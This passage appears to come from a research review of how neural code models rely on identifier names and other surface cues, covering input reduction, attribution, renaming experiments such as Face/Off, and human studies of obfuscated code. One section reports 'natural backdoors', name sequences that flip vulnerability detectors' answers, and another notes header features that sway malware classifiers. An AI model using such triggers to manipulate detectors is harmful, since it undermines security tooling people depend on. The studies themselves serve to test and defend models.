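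Signal-aware recall counts a detection only if the flaw survives the reduction. Suppose a dataset has 100 vulnerable functions, a detector flags 95 of them, and the flaw survives in 57 of the reduced versions. Ordinary recall is 0.95 and signal-aware recall is 0.57. In the actual experiments, across three kinds of network and several datasets, recall fell from the high 90s to about 60% or below when measured this way.

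Deletion also exposed the opposite error. One function sets `b` to 78 and then writes to position `b` of a 69-element array. A network with an F1 score of 99% correctly flagged the function, but changed its answer when the condition `if (b < a)` was shortened to `if (b)`, even though both versions write past the end of the array.

A serious objection to input reduction is that it leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) raised this objection for models of ordinary language. In its experiments, models classified sentences with high confidence even after they had been cut to a few words that made little sense to people. The paper attributes this to networks being overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Code2Vec's confident answer on `s.onCreate()` might similarly come from a quirk in how it handles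 odd inputs, and reveal little about how it handles whole methods. Requiring the code to compile, as Suneja and colleagues did, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, deleted whole branches of the parse tree, the nested structure that a compiler builds from a program's text. Every version their method tries therefore follows Java's grammar, compared with only about 10% of the versions from the older method. Their method also removed 20% more tokens on average.

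It also listed key tokens, those that remained in at least half of the reduced programs for a given name. For `main`, these included `void`, `String` and `args`, all from the standard first line of a Java main method. Renaming a listed variable in the full program changed the prediction about 22% of the time, compared with 12% for variables in general. Reduction therefore does find some tokens that affect predictions on unreduced programs.

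The fragment that remains depends on how the deletions proceed. For one `main` method, deleting characters left a call to `Main`, deleting tokens left the parameter `args`, and deleting branches left the method's signature, its return type and parameters. Code2Seq predicted `main` in all three cases, so a short sufficient fragment does not prove that the model ignored the rest of the program. Signal-aware recall has the same problem, because a detector might respond to both the flaw and an incidental word, and it would lose credit if the reducer happened to keep only the word.

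Code that can be deleted without changing a model's answer can still have a large influence on the answer's probability, which a reduction that records only the final answer does not show. Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, looked for deletions that left the answer the same but changed its probability by at least 10 percentage points. They tested seven models on 1,000 programs each. They found such deletions in about 95% of programs for variable misuse, 65–75% for method naming, and 46–55% for vulnerability detection and code search. The deleted tokens were often ordinary ones such as `if`, `return`, `=` and `0`, and some deletions made the model more confident.

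### Learned patterns as formal rules

A fragment shows one input that produces a given prediction. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, tried to describe all the inputs for which Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict a given method name. They reduced training methods to "seeds", the smallest sets of statements that, together with the method's header, produce the same prediction. They then varied the seeds, surrounded them with other code, and kept the versions for which the model predicted the same name. From these they derived a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules like those that define a programming language's syntax.

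Most seeds had no more than two statements. Seeds averaged 12–19 tokens, or 18–24% of a method, depending on the model and dataset. Two of the methods were called `saveBitmapToFile`, and the central operation in both was a call that compresses an image. Neither seed included that call. One seed closed the output file and logged the message "failed to save frame", while the other displayed messages about whether the save had succeeded. Changing the word `Bitmap` in the header to `Image` also led Code2Seq to predict a different name.

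Putting the seeds back into full-sized methods partly addresses the objection that the fragments are unnatural. Code2Seq still predicted `saveBitmapToFile` when loops and conditions from unrelated programs surrounded the messages. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a good score on a fragment alone, although the combined programs were often nonsense. The seeds also came from methods in the training data, so some may reflect memorisation of particular examples.

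The grammars are less complete than they look. Wang and Wang assume that once edits to a method in the training set have changed the prediction, further edits in the same direction never restore it. They found no violation but did not prove the assumption. Many methods also had more than one seed, which fits the earlier results with different reducers.

### Attribution

A widely used attribution method, integrated gradients, compares the real input x with a blank baseline x′. It moves from one to the other in small steps and adds up how strongly the model's output F responds to each unit along the way:

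contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for x and x′. Suppose a model reports a flaw only when two tokens, a and b, are both present. If a and b equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, the output is F = ab, and each token gets a contribution of ½. For a model that reports a flaw when either token is present, F = a + b − ab, and each token again gets ½. Deletion distinguishes the two models, because the first changes its answer when either token is deleted, while the second does so only when both are. Deletion and attribution therefore measure different things, and some disagreement between them is expected.

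An early application to machine code was *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, in which Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) studied MalConv, a network that takes the raw bytes of a Windows program and labels the file as malware or harmless. A Windows program file begins with headers, which hold the information the system needs to load it, followed by sections for code and data. The main headers contributed more to the output than any other part of the file, though the code section also had a large effect. MalConv also gave weight to bytes in the DOS header, a remnant of an older operating system. Modern Windows uses only two fields of that header, so the other bytes don't affect what the program does there.

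*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) reports similar behaviour in another classifier. An incorrect checksum counted towards a prediction of malware, because a large share of malicious files have one. The Rich header, which Microsoft's linker adds when it builds a program, counted towards a prediction of harmless, because a fair amount of malware is built with other tools. Both features correlate with the label without determining what the program does when it runs.

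### Whether the important lines are the flawed lines

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, used attribution to test source-code detectors on a large scale. They added up the token contributions on each line, rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1, and compared them with labels that mark the flawed lines. Their measure is called Detection Alignment:

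DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the relevance of line l, and gₗ is 1 if the line is flawed and 0 otherwise. For example, if line 3 of a four-line function is flawed and the lines' relevances are 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the minimums add up to 0.5 and the maximums to 2.5, so the alignment is 0.2. The alignment is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a vulnerable function that the detector misses.

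They tested transformer detectors on BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. They calculated relevance in four ways: from attention weights (which control how a transformer combines positions) in the first and last encoder layers, from layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the output score backwards through the network), and from integrated gradients. These are the results for the detectors also trained on BigVul:

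| Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

LineVul and CodeT5 had more than twice CodeBERT's F1 score but were no better aligned on most of the measures, so their higher scores apparently did not come from relying more on the flawed lines.

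The low absolute values are harder to interpret. If the flawed line has a relevance of 1 and each of 20 other lines has 0.2, the alignment is again only 0.2, although the flawed line ranks first. A sound judgement may also depend on lines without a flaw label, such as the one that sets the size of a buffer. The detectors could also process only 510 tokens of code, which cut short about 40% of the vulnerable functions, some perhaps before the flawed line.

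The ranking also depends on the attribution method. CodeT5 is the best aligned of the three by last-layer attention and the worst by relevance propagation and integrated gradients. All four methods show low alignment, so the overall finding does not depend on any one of them, but small differences between detectors mean little. Attention and deletion agreed better in Rabin and colleagues' 2021 experiments, where 64% to 86% of the tokens that survived reduction, depending on the model, were also among those with the most attention.

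In one example from Pintore and colleagues, a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign, another collection of C and C++ functions, correctly flagged a function with a flawed call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. But the detector gave high relevance to other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`. This may be because it learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws, since `memcpy` appears in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. These counts are not enough to show that, because `memcpy` may be just as common in Devign's harmless functions.

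### Natural backdoors

Adding a suspected cue to a program is a more direct test than looking for it in a prediction. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for token sequences that push a model towards a chosen answer when they appear in a variable or function name. They call these sequences natural backdoors because they act like the hidden triggers an attacker might plant in training data, but arise from ordinary training on untampered data.

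In vulnerability detection, these names changed 62% of the answers from UniXcoder, a pretrained code model, in one direction and 74% in the other. The figures were 18% and 57% for CodeBERT, and 3% and 10% for CodeT5. The three detectors' original accuracy was only 60–66%, so many of their answers may have been close to the decision threshold.

Effects were smaller in tasks where the model writes its answer. Names chosen to turn a word in a summary into its opposite, such as "open" into "close", succeeded in 1–22% of cases for the same three models, and in 3–10% for versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with about a billion parameters. In code repair, the success rate was 1–9%.

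Chen and colleagues traced part of the effect to the training data. In the code search and summarisation tests on CodeBERT, every sequence contained at least one token that had an unusually strong association with the target answer. Removing that token weakened the effect much more than removing the others. In vulnerability detection, changing seven training settings one at a time, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, made little difference to the effect.

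But the most strongly associated tokens worked only slightly better than random ones when used alone. The model had apparently learned to respond to combinations of tokens, which a ranking of individual tokens can miss.

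## Renaming experiments: the same program with different names

Renaming experiments change only the names in a program. Unlike the odd fragments left by deletion, a renamed program is complete, still runs and gives the same results. Experimenters also choose the new names, so they can test whether a model's predictions only get worse without the old names or also shift to match the new ones.

### Neutral names and misleading names

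For example, a function called `largest` might return the largest number in a list. A neutral version might call the function `func0` and its variables `var0` and `var1`. A misleading version might call the function `count_vowels` and its variables `vowels` and `letter`.

If a model describes the version with neutral names less accurately than the original, it may only have lost useful information. If it says the version with misleading names counts vowels, it has followed the names rather than the code. A lower score with misleading names isn't enough to show this, because the mismatch might simply confuse the model. Its wrong answers also have to shift towards what the false names suggest.

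### Face/Off

Shen and colleagues designed an evaluation called Face/Off to make both comparisons. It appeared in September 2026, but every model in it dates from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation. Each program comes in four versions:

- original names
- similar names, with related meanings
- placeholders, such as `func0` and `var1`
- misleading names, which come from another program picked at random

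They renamed only the functions, parameters and variables that a snippet itself defines, and tested the models on four tasks. The first three, matching, search and summarisation, use 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with descriptions. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a function. In search, it ranks functions against a description and scores 100 if the right function comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on, averaged over all queries. In summarisation, it writes one sentence about a function, and ROUGE-L measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference description. In the fourth task, completion, it continues a half-written function from HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, without the problem statement, and the score is the percentage of completions that pass the tests.

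| Task and model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching: Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching: GPT-4o mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search: CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search: GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
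| Search: Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarisation: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Summarisation: Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Summarisation: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Summarisation: GPT-4o mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion: Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
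| Completion: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion: GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

(Shen and colleagues also give GPT-3.5 Turbo's matching score with placeholders as 71.5, which would put placeholders level with similar names for that model.)

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every row. In matching, half of the descriptions are wrong, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. The models answered "no" more often as the names got worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 57% of the correct descriptions with original names and 15% with misleading ones, while still rejecting nearly all the wrong descriptions. Llama 3 also accepted 18% of the wrong descriptions when the names were misleading.

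In code completion, placeholder names did little harm and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score by three points. All four models did worse with similar names than with placeholders. Shen and colleagues suggest that a placeholder is at least consistent, while a similar name may bring in its own associations. Misleading names lowered scores by 11 to 29 points. One function computed the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count` and the variable holding the mean was renamed `even_count`, the model wrote code to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference.

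The summarisation scores are weaker evidence because they measure overlap in wording, which doesn't require much understanding of the code. A summary can apparently get most of its score by mentioning the right topic. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each program into random order, GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 15.0, the same as it did for intact programs with placeholders.

When Shen and colleagues replaced one name in each program, summaries suffered most if it was the function's name (an average score of 16.8), even though that name occurred only about once per snippet. They suffered less if it was a parameter (18.5) and least if it was a local variable (19.0).

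To test names defined outside a snippet, Shen and colleagues added a line at the top that gives the outside function a new local name, then used that name in the rest of the snippet. As a control, they inserted similar but useless lines without this renaming. Compared with placeholders plus useless lines, renaming the outside functions lowered the four models' scores in matching by another 2 to 4 points. The control was important because useless lines alone, with all the original names in place, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 78.3% to 64.0%, while the other three models lost less than a point.

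### Choosing between two descriptions

A model can fail the matching test just by answering yes less often. Shen and colleagues therefore also had each model choose between the correct description and the description of the program the misleading names came from.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
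| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Placeholders made almost no difference for three of the four models, which could choose the correct description from the code alone. The points they had lost to placeholders in matching probably reflected caution more than an inability to read the program. With misleading names, the same three models chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it almost half the time. The wrong description always fitted the false names, so these errors are direct evidence that the names misled the models.

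The summaries shifted in the same direction, but by less. With misleading names, they were more similar to the other program's description than to an unrelated one, but still most similar to the correct description.

### When the code settles the answer

Names are legitimately useful in all four tasks, since a description or a completion depends partly on what the programmer meant. Shen and colleagues added a control in which names shouldn't matter. A model had to choose the type of one variable in a Python program from 15 labels, such as whole number, text or list. They kept only variables whose type follows from the nearby code. For example, if a program sets a variable to 0 and then only adds 1 to it, the variable holds a whole number whatever its name is. They also removed type annotations and comments that would give the answer away.

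This left 317 variables from 217 projects. Each appeared with its original name, with a placeholder, and with a real name that usually goes with a different type.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the six differences from the original names was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between GPT-4o mini's two renamed conditions, where the model scored 5.4 points higher with the misleading names. The test could therefore detect an effect of about that size, which is much smaller than the 20 to 40 points the models lost to misleading names when they chose between two descriptions. The models mostly used the evidence in the code when it was close by and easy to use, so they do not always favour names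 over code.

However, the control differs from the main experiments in more than the task. It renamed only one variable and left every other name in the program correct, whereas the main experiments replaced all the local names. Local variables were also the kind of name with the least influence on summaries. Many of the types were simple enough that scores were close to the maximum, and errors were concentrated in dictionaries, which map keys to values. A fuller test would give every name in the program a misleading replacement and still use a question with an answer determined by the code.

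### Warnings and retraining

A warning should help if the models followed false names only because they had no reason to doubt them. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt in the summarisation task. One included examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. In the other, they told the model that the names might have been altered and asked it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores on misleading names rose, but with every prompt they remained below the scores on the original names. The best results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were also lower than their scores on programs that already had placeholders. A model that replaced the names properly should have scored about the same as on those programs.

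For smaller models they changed the fine-tuning data, using either placeholders throughout or an equal mixture of original programs and programs with placeholders. These are the summarisation scores:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | original names | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CodeBERT | placeholders | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| CodeBERT | mixture | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
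| CodeT5 | original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5 | placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | mixture | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | original names | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | placeholders | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | mixture | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Shen and colleagues count these as failures because a gap to the original names always remained. That standard is probably too strict, since some of the words in a reference description can only come from the names. The gap between placeholders and misleading names is a better measure of misdirection. The mixture widened that gap from 3.9 points to 5.5 for CodeBERT, from 5.1 to 6.9 for CodeT5, and from 1.3 to 4.6 for DeepSeek-Coder. It trains a model to use names when they are available and manage without them otherwise, but it contains no programs with misleading names, so the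 model isn't rewarded for checking names against the code.

### Class summaries and program outputs

How much a model's performance drops when names are removed also depends on how informative the names were. In 2025, Le and colleagues compared ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, with LiveCodeBench, whose competition programs tend to use variable names like `n` or `s`. The median name length is about eight characters in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own.

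On ClassEval, renaming lowered the score for GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 86.2 to 66.4, Qwen3-Coder's from 87.2 to 72.1 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. On LiveCodeBench, three of the models lost only 3 to 6 points, and Llama 4's score rose slightly.

One of the ClassEval programs implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but after the names were changed, it described line by line how the program updates a grid and adds to neighbouring cells. This is mostly because renaming removed information, not because the new names were misleading. Someone who knows Minesweeper might still recognise it from the renamed code, so the model may also have missed evidence that remained. A summary score can't distinguish missed evidence from lost information.

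For the stricter test of execution prediction, Le and colleagues selected the programs with the most branching, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each model five times on each program. They used four kinds of new name: placeholders, look-alikes (long strings that are hard to tell apart), terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. These are the percentages of correct answers on a single attempt:

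| Benchmark and model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval: Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
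| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowers nearly every score, but the pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that the new names mislead the models. If the models were following the meanings of names, misleading names should lower scores the most. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered GPT-4o's score by less than a point, and the largest drop for all four models came from look-alike names, which have no meaning to follow. A tokeniser cuts these long strings of near-identical characters into pieces that differ little from one variable to the next, so a model tracking values through a loop can easily mix the variables up. A person reading the code would have the same trouble.

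The samples are also small. Each of the 37 programs accounts for 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's 6.4-point drop with placeholders on ClassEval represents two or three programs. Part of the loss on LiveCodeBench may come from disrupted recall, since GPT-4o and Llama 4 repeated old published answers less often after renaming. These results show that renaming can affect a task that doesn't depend on names, but they are weak evidence that the models treated the names as accurate descriptions of the code.

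### Swapped built-in functions

In an older experiment, an explicit instruction in the program contradicted the usual meanings of function names. Python lets a program redefine its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints a value and `print` returns its length. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a line like this before 1,000 functions from GitHub. They gave each model the line, the function's header and its description, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, and to a correct version with the two names exchanged.

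Every model they scored this way gave the wrong body a higher probability every time. In two families of general language models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the gap was wider for larger models. This is called inverse scaling, because larger models normally do better. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend of this kind. Chat models don't provide these probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 less than 4%.

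The test is extreme, because `len` returned a length in practically all the code these models had trained on, and a larger model learns that regularity more thoroughly. The test also compares the probabilities of two finished texts, so a model cannot work through the consequences of the first line before it answers.

Later evidence on the swap is indirect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found minimal inverse scaling when reasoning models reasoned for longer on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition whose format the swap experiment follows. That result concerns reasoning length, not model size, and it doesn't settle how a 2026 model would handle a swapped `len`.

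### Renaming tests on newer models

Spiess and colleagues avoided the problem with look-alike names. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in CruxEval, a benchmark of small Python functions, with common names from 50 popular Python projects. The new names are familiar to a model but have nothing to do with the function. Across 14 models, accuracy at predicting outputs fell by an average of 4.3 points, or 2.8 if one leaves out GPT-5.2. The three strongest models, all from 2025, responded very differently:

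| Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro's small drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the benchmark in its published form and between 76% and 80% on every variation, with or without renaming, so names were not the particular problem. Its accuracy was 76.4% when Spiess and colleagues rearranged the code without renaming anything, and 79.6% when they changed only the inputs. It was 76.2% when they changed only the prompt, by adding instructions to track types and errors.

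Spiess and colleagues also used each model's default settings. GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, so the 75.8% is for the model answering without reasoning first. Names still matter in reasoning models, however, where *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) connects misleading names with more high-confidence errors.

Renaming also makes coding agents, which search through a whole project and edit it, slower and less successful. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They changed a project's own names everywhere the agent looked, including file paths, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names and ran them on the unchanged project. The share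 of bugs fixed fell from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The agents also took 33% to 112% more actions.

Familiarity with these projects seems to explain much of the loss. Chen and colleagues changed the names, reworded the bug report, reordered the definitions in a file, and rewrote the code near the bug. Together these changes reduced the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that GPT-5.4-mini fixed from 46.8% to 35.6%. Of 110 bugs newer than the model, it fixed 19 (17.27%) both with and without the changes. With a sample this small, the comparison could easily miss a loss of a few points.

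The agents' extra actions fit the same explanation, since more than 80% went into exploring the project and few into editing or testing. In a case from the web framework Django, the agent needed 217 actions after the renaming, up from 37, and submitted the same fix. With the original names, it had been able to search in roughly the right place. Losing that ability is different from misjudging what a piece of code does because of its name.

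A narrower study found that a model often kept false names even when it had apparently interpreted the code correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 two JavaScript programs with false names. In single trials on readable code, the model corrected the names. When asked to restore obfuscated versions, it usually kept them, often beside a comment that described the operation correctly. Asking it to check the names didn't help, but asking for a fresh implementation mostly did. The model may have treated restoration as translation and preserved the names as part of the original text. One author designed the programs and judged the comments, knowing which names were false, so the finding needs repeating. Still, it suggests that a model can give a wrong name without having misread the code.

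### Names as evidence

A model that follows names is arguably doing nothing wrong, because names are usually good evidence of what code does. People rely on them too, and false names can mislead experienced programmers.

A simple calculation shows how far this defence goes. Suppose that 99% of functions with `max` in their name return the largest value and the other 1% return the smallest. A model reads the body of one and concludes that it returns the smallest, but its readings of such code are right only 95% of the time. The odds that the function returns the largest value after all are

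(0.99 × 0.05) : (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2 : 1

The model should go with the name, and will be right 84% of the time. If its readings were right 99.9% of the time, the name would have only a 9% chance of being correct, and the model should go with the code. In general, when there are two possible answers, a model should follow the more reliable source.

Some of the evidence against the models is therefore weaker than it seems. Three of the models in Face/Off were right about 99% of the time when they chose between two descriptions of programs whose names had been replaced with placeholders. If names in ordinary code are accurate even more often than that, a model could still be right more often by following the name than by reading the code. Face/Off does not measure how often names in real projects are false, and Shen and colleagues say that their misleading names are a stress test, not a sample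 of everyday code.

In reply to the objection, they say the fault lies in how a model resolves a conflict between a name and the code. They don't expect it to ignore names. A careful reader who sees `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)` has reason to distrust the other names in that function, and more reason if told that the names may be false. The prompt experiments come closest to testing this. The warning gave the models less reason to trust the names, but their summaries improved only part of the way. CREAM, a training method from 2023, tries to separate the helpful influence of names on a model from the misleading influence.

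Some evidence suggests that models have the information they would need to recognise a variable's job without relying on its name. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained simple classifiers to identify a variable's job, such as keeping a running total, from a model's internal activations. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the classifiers' ranking score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

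Replacing names can even help when the originals are unreliable. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which models looked for implementations of known algorithms. Random names raised precision by 5 points for a GPT model, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral, and the models still found a large portion of the implementations. Precision may have risen because the models could no longer mistake a method for a particular sorting algorithm just because it was called `sort`.

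Relying on names is hardest to defend when the task is to predict a program's output, because a model that follows a short program step by step can work out the answer almost for certain without using the names. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4% on renamed programs, which shows that a model can come close to this on small functions.

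## Comparison with human programmers on obfuscated code

People also use names to read code, so a model's drop in performance after renaming is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Researchers who study how programmers understand code call familiar cues beacons. A beacon can be a telling name or a recognisable piece of code, such as the lines that swap two values inside a sorting loop. According to *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), programmers use beacons to form a hypothesis about what a program does. They then test the hypothesis by tracing the code line by line, running the code on chosen inputs, or looking for beacons that contradict the hypothesis. The review *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) notes that assumptions based on such cues can go unchecked, and that false cues lead programmers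 to misunderstand the code.

### Beacons that mislead people

Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the output of ten short programs. One program sets a variable called `added` to 4, passes it twice to each of two functions, `add_1` and `twice`, and then prints it. The functions change only their own copy of the number and return nothing, so the program prints 4. About half of the participants got this wrong. Hansen and colleagues expected the wrong answer to be 22, which the program would print if the functions did what their names imply. More than half of the participants had used Python for a year or less, so some may not have known that the functions leave the original variable unchanged, and participants with more experience were less likely to answer 22.

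Hansen and colleagues also report a result that inexperience doesn't explain as easily. In one program, a line that printed "Done counting" was inside a loop and so ran on every pass. When two blank lines separated it from the line above, 59% of answers treated it as coming after the loop, compared with 15% when there was no gap. Blank lines don't affect what a Python program does, and they found no sign that experience helped. In a third program, experienced Python programmers were more likely to make a particular mistake, apparently because they expected a later step to use the results of the step before it.

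Variable names can mislead programmers even when nobody intended them to. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, gave nine professional developers six methods from production code, either with the original variable names or with single letters. In three methods, developers understood the code significantly faster with the original names. In the other three, the original names gave no significant advantage because they were poor or misleading. Avidan's thesis on the experiment concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) points out that the original programmers presumably did not mean to mislead anyone. Six methods are far too few to estimate how often names in real projects are misleading, but the result is a reason to doubt that nearly all of them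 are accurate.

### Five versions of each function

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested 50 undergraduate computer science students on 20 functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, each under 15 lines long. The students had 75 minutes to predict 12 outputs each, with pencil and paper and without running any code. Each function came in five versions, and no student saw two versions of the same function:

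- original code
- meaningless names, such as `var_bc5a`
- misleading names from other programs, all from one subject area so that they seemed to belong together
- control-flow flattening
- flattening combined with meaningless names

The function had a neutral name such as `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, so even the original code lacked the kind of name that most influences models' summaries.

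Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a program's steps run. László and Kiss (2009), in *Obfuscating C++ Programs via Control Flow Flattening*, illustrate it with a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100:

```
i = 1; s = 0;
while (i <= 100) { s += i; i++; }
```

With slightly simplified names, the flattened version is:

```
state = 1;
while (state != 0) {
  switch (state) {
    case 1: i = 1; s = 0; state = 2; break;
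    case 2: if (i <= 100) state = 3; else state = 0; break;
    case 3: s += i; i++; state = 2; break;
  }
}
```

The method cuts the program into numbered blocks and puts them side by side in a `switch`, which runs the block whose number is in `state`. Each block ends by setting `state` to choose the next one. Here the program runs block 1, then alternates between blocks 2 and 3 until `i` reaches 101, when block 2 sets `state` to 0 and the program stops. Both versions compute the sum 5,050, but a reader of the second has to reconstruct the original loop from the assignments to `state`. In 23 test functions, flattening raised cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through a function) about fourfold on average.

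Nguyen and colleagues used a different tool for JavaScript. It moved operations such as `x == y` into helper functions with random names and wrote some numbers in hexadecimal. Flattened code is therefore not the same test in the two languages.

### How the students did

The students got 36.5% of the 600 answers right. Their accuracy fell from 40.5% on the original code to 31.1% on the version with both flattening and meaningless names. Even this drop (from 53 of 131 answers to 37 of 119) is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with misleading names, but the margin of error is about 12 points, so the overall figures can't establish whether such names reduced the students' accuracy.

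Some wrong answers were clearly guesses from surface cues. One function computes a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, and the correct output for the input 14 was 927. Only one of the twelve answers to the versions with original or misleading names was right. Most of the others were small Fibonacci numbers or numbers close to 14.

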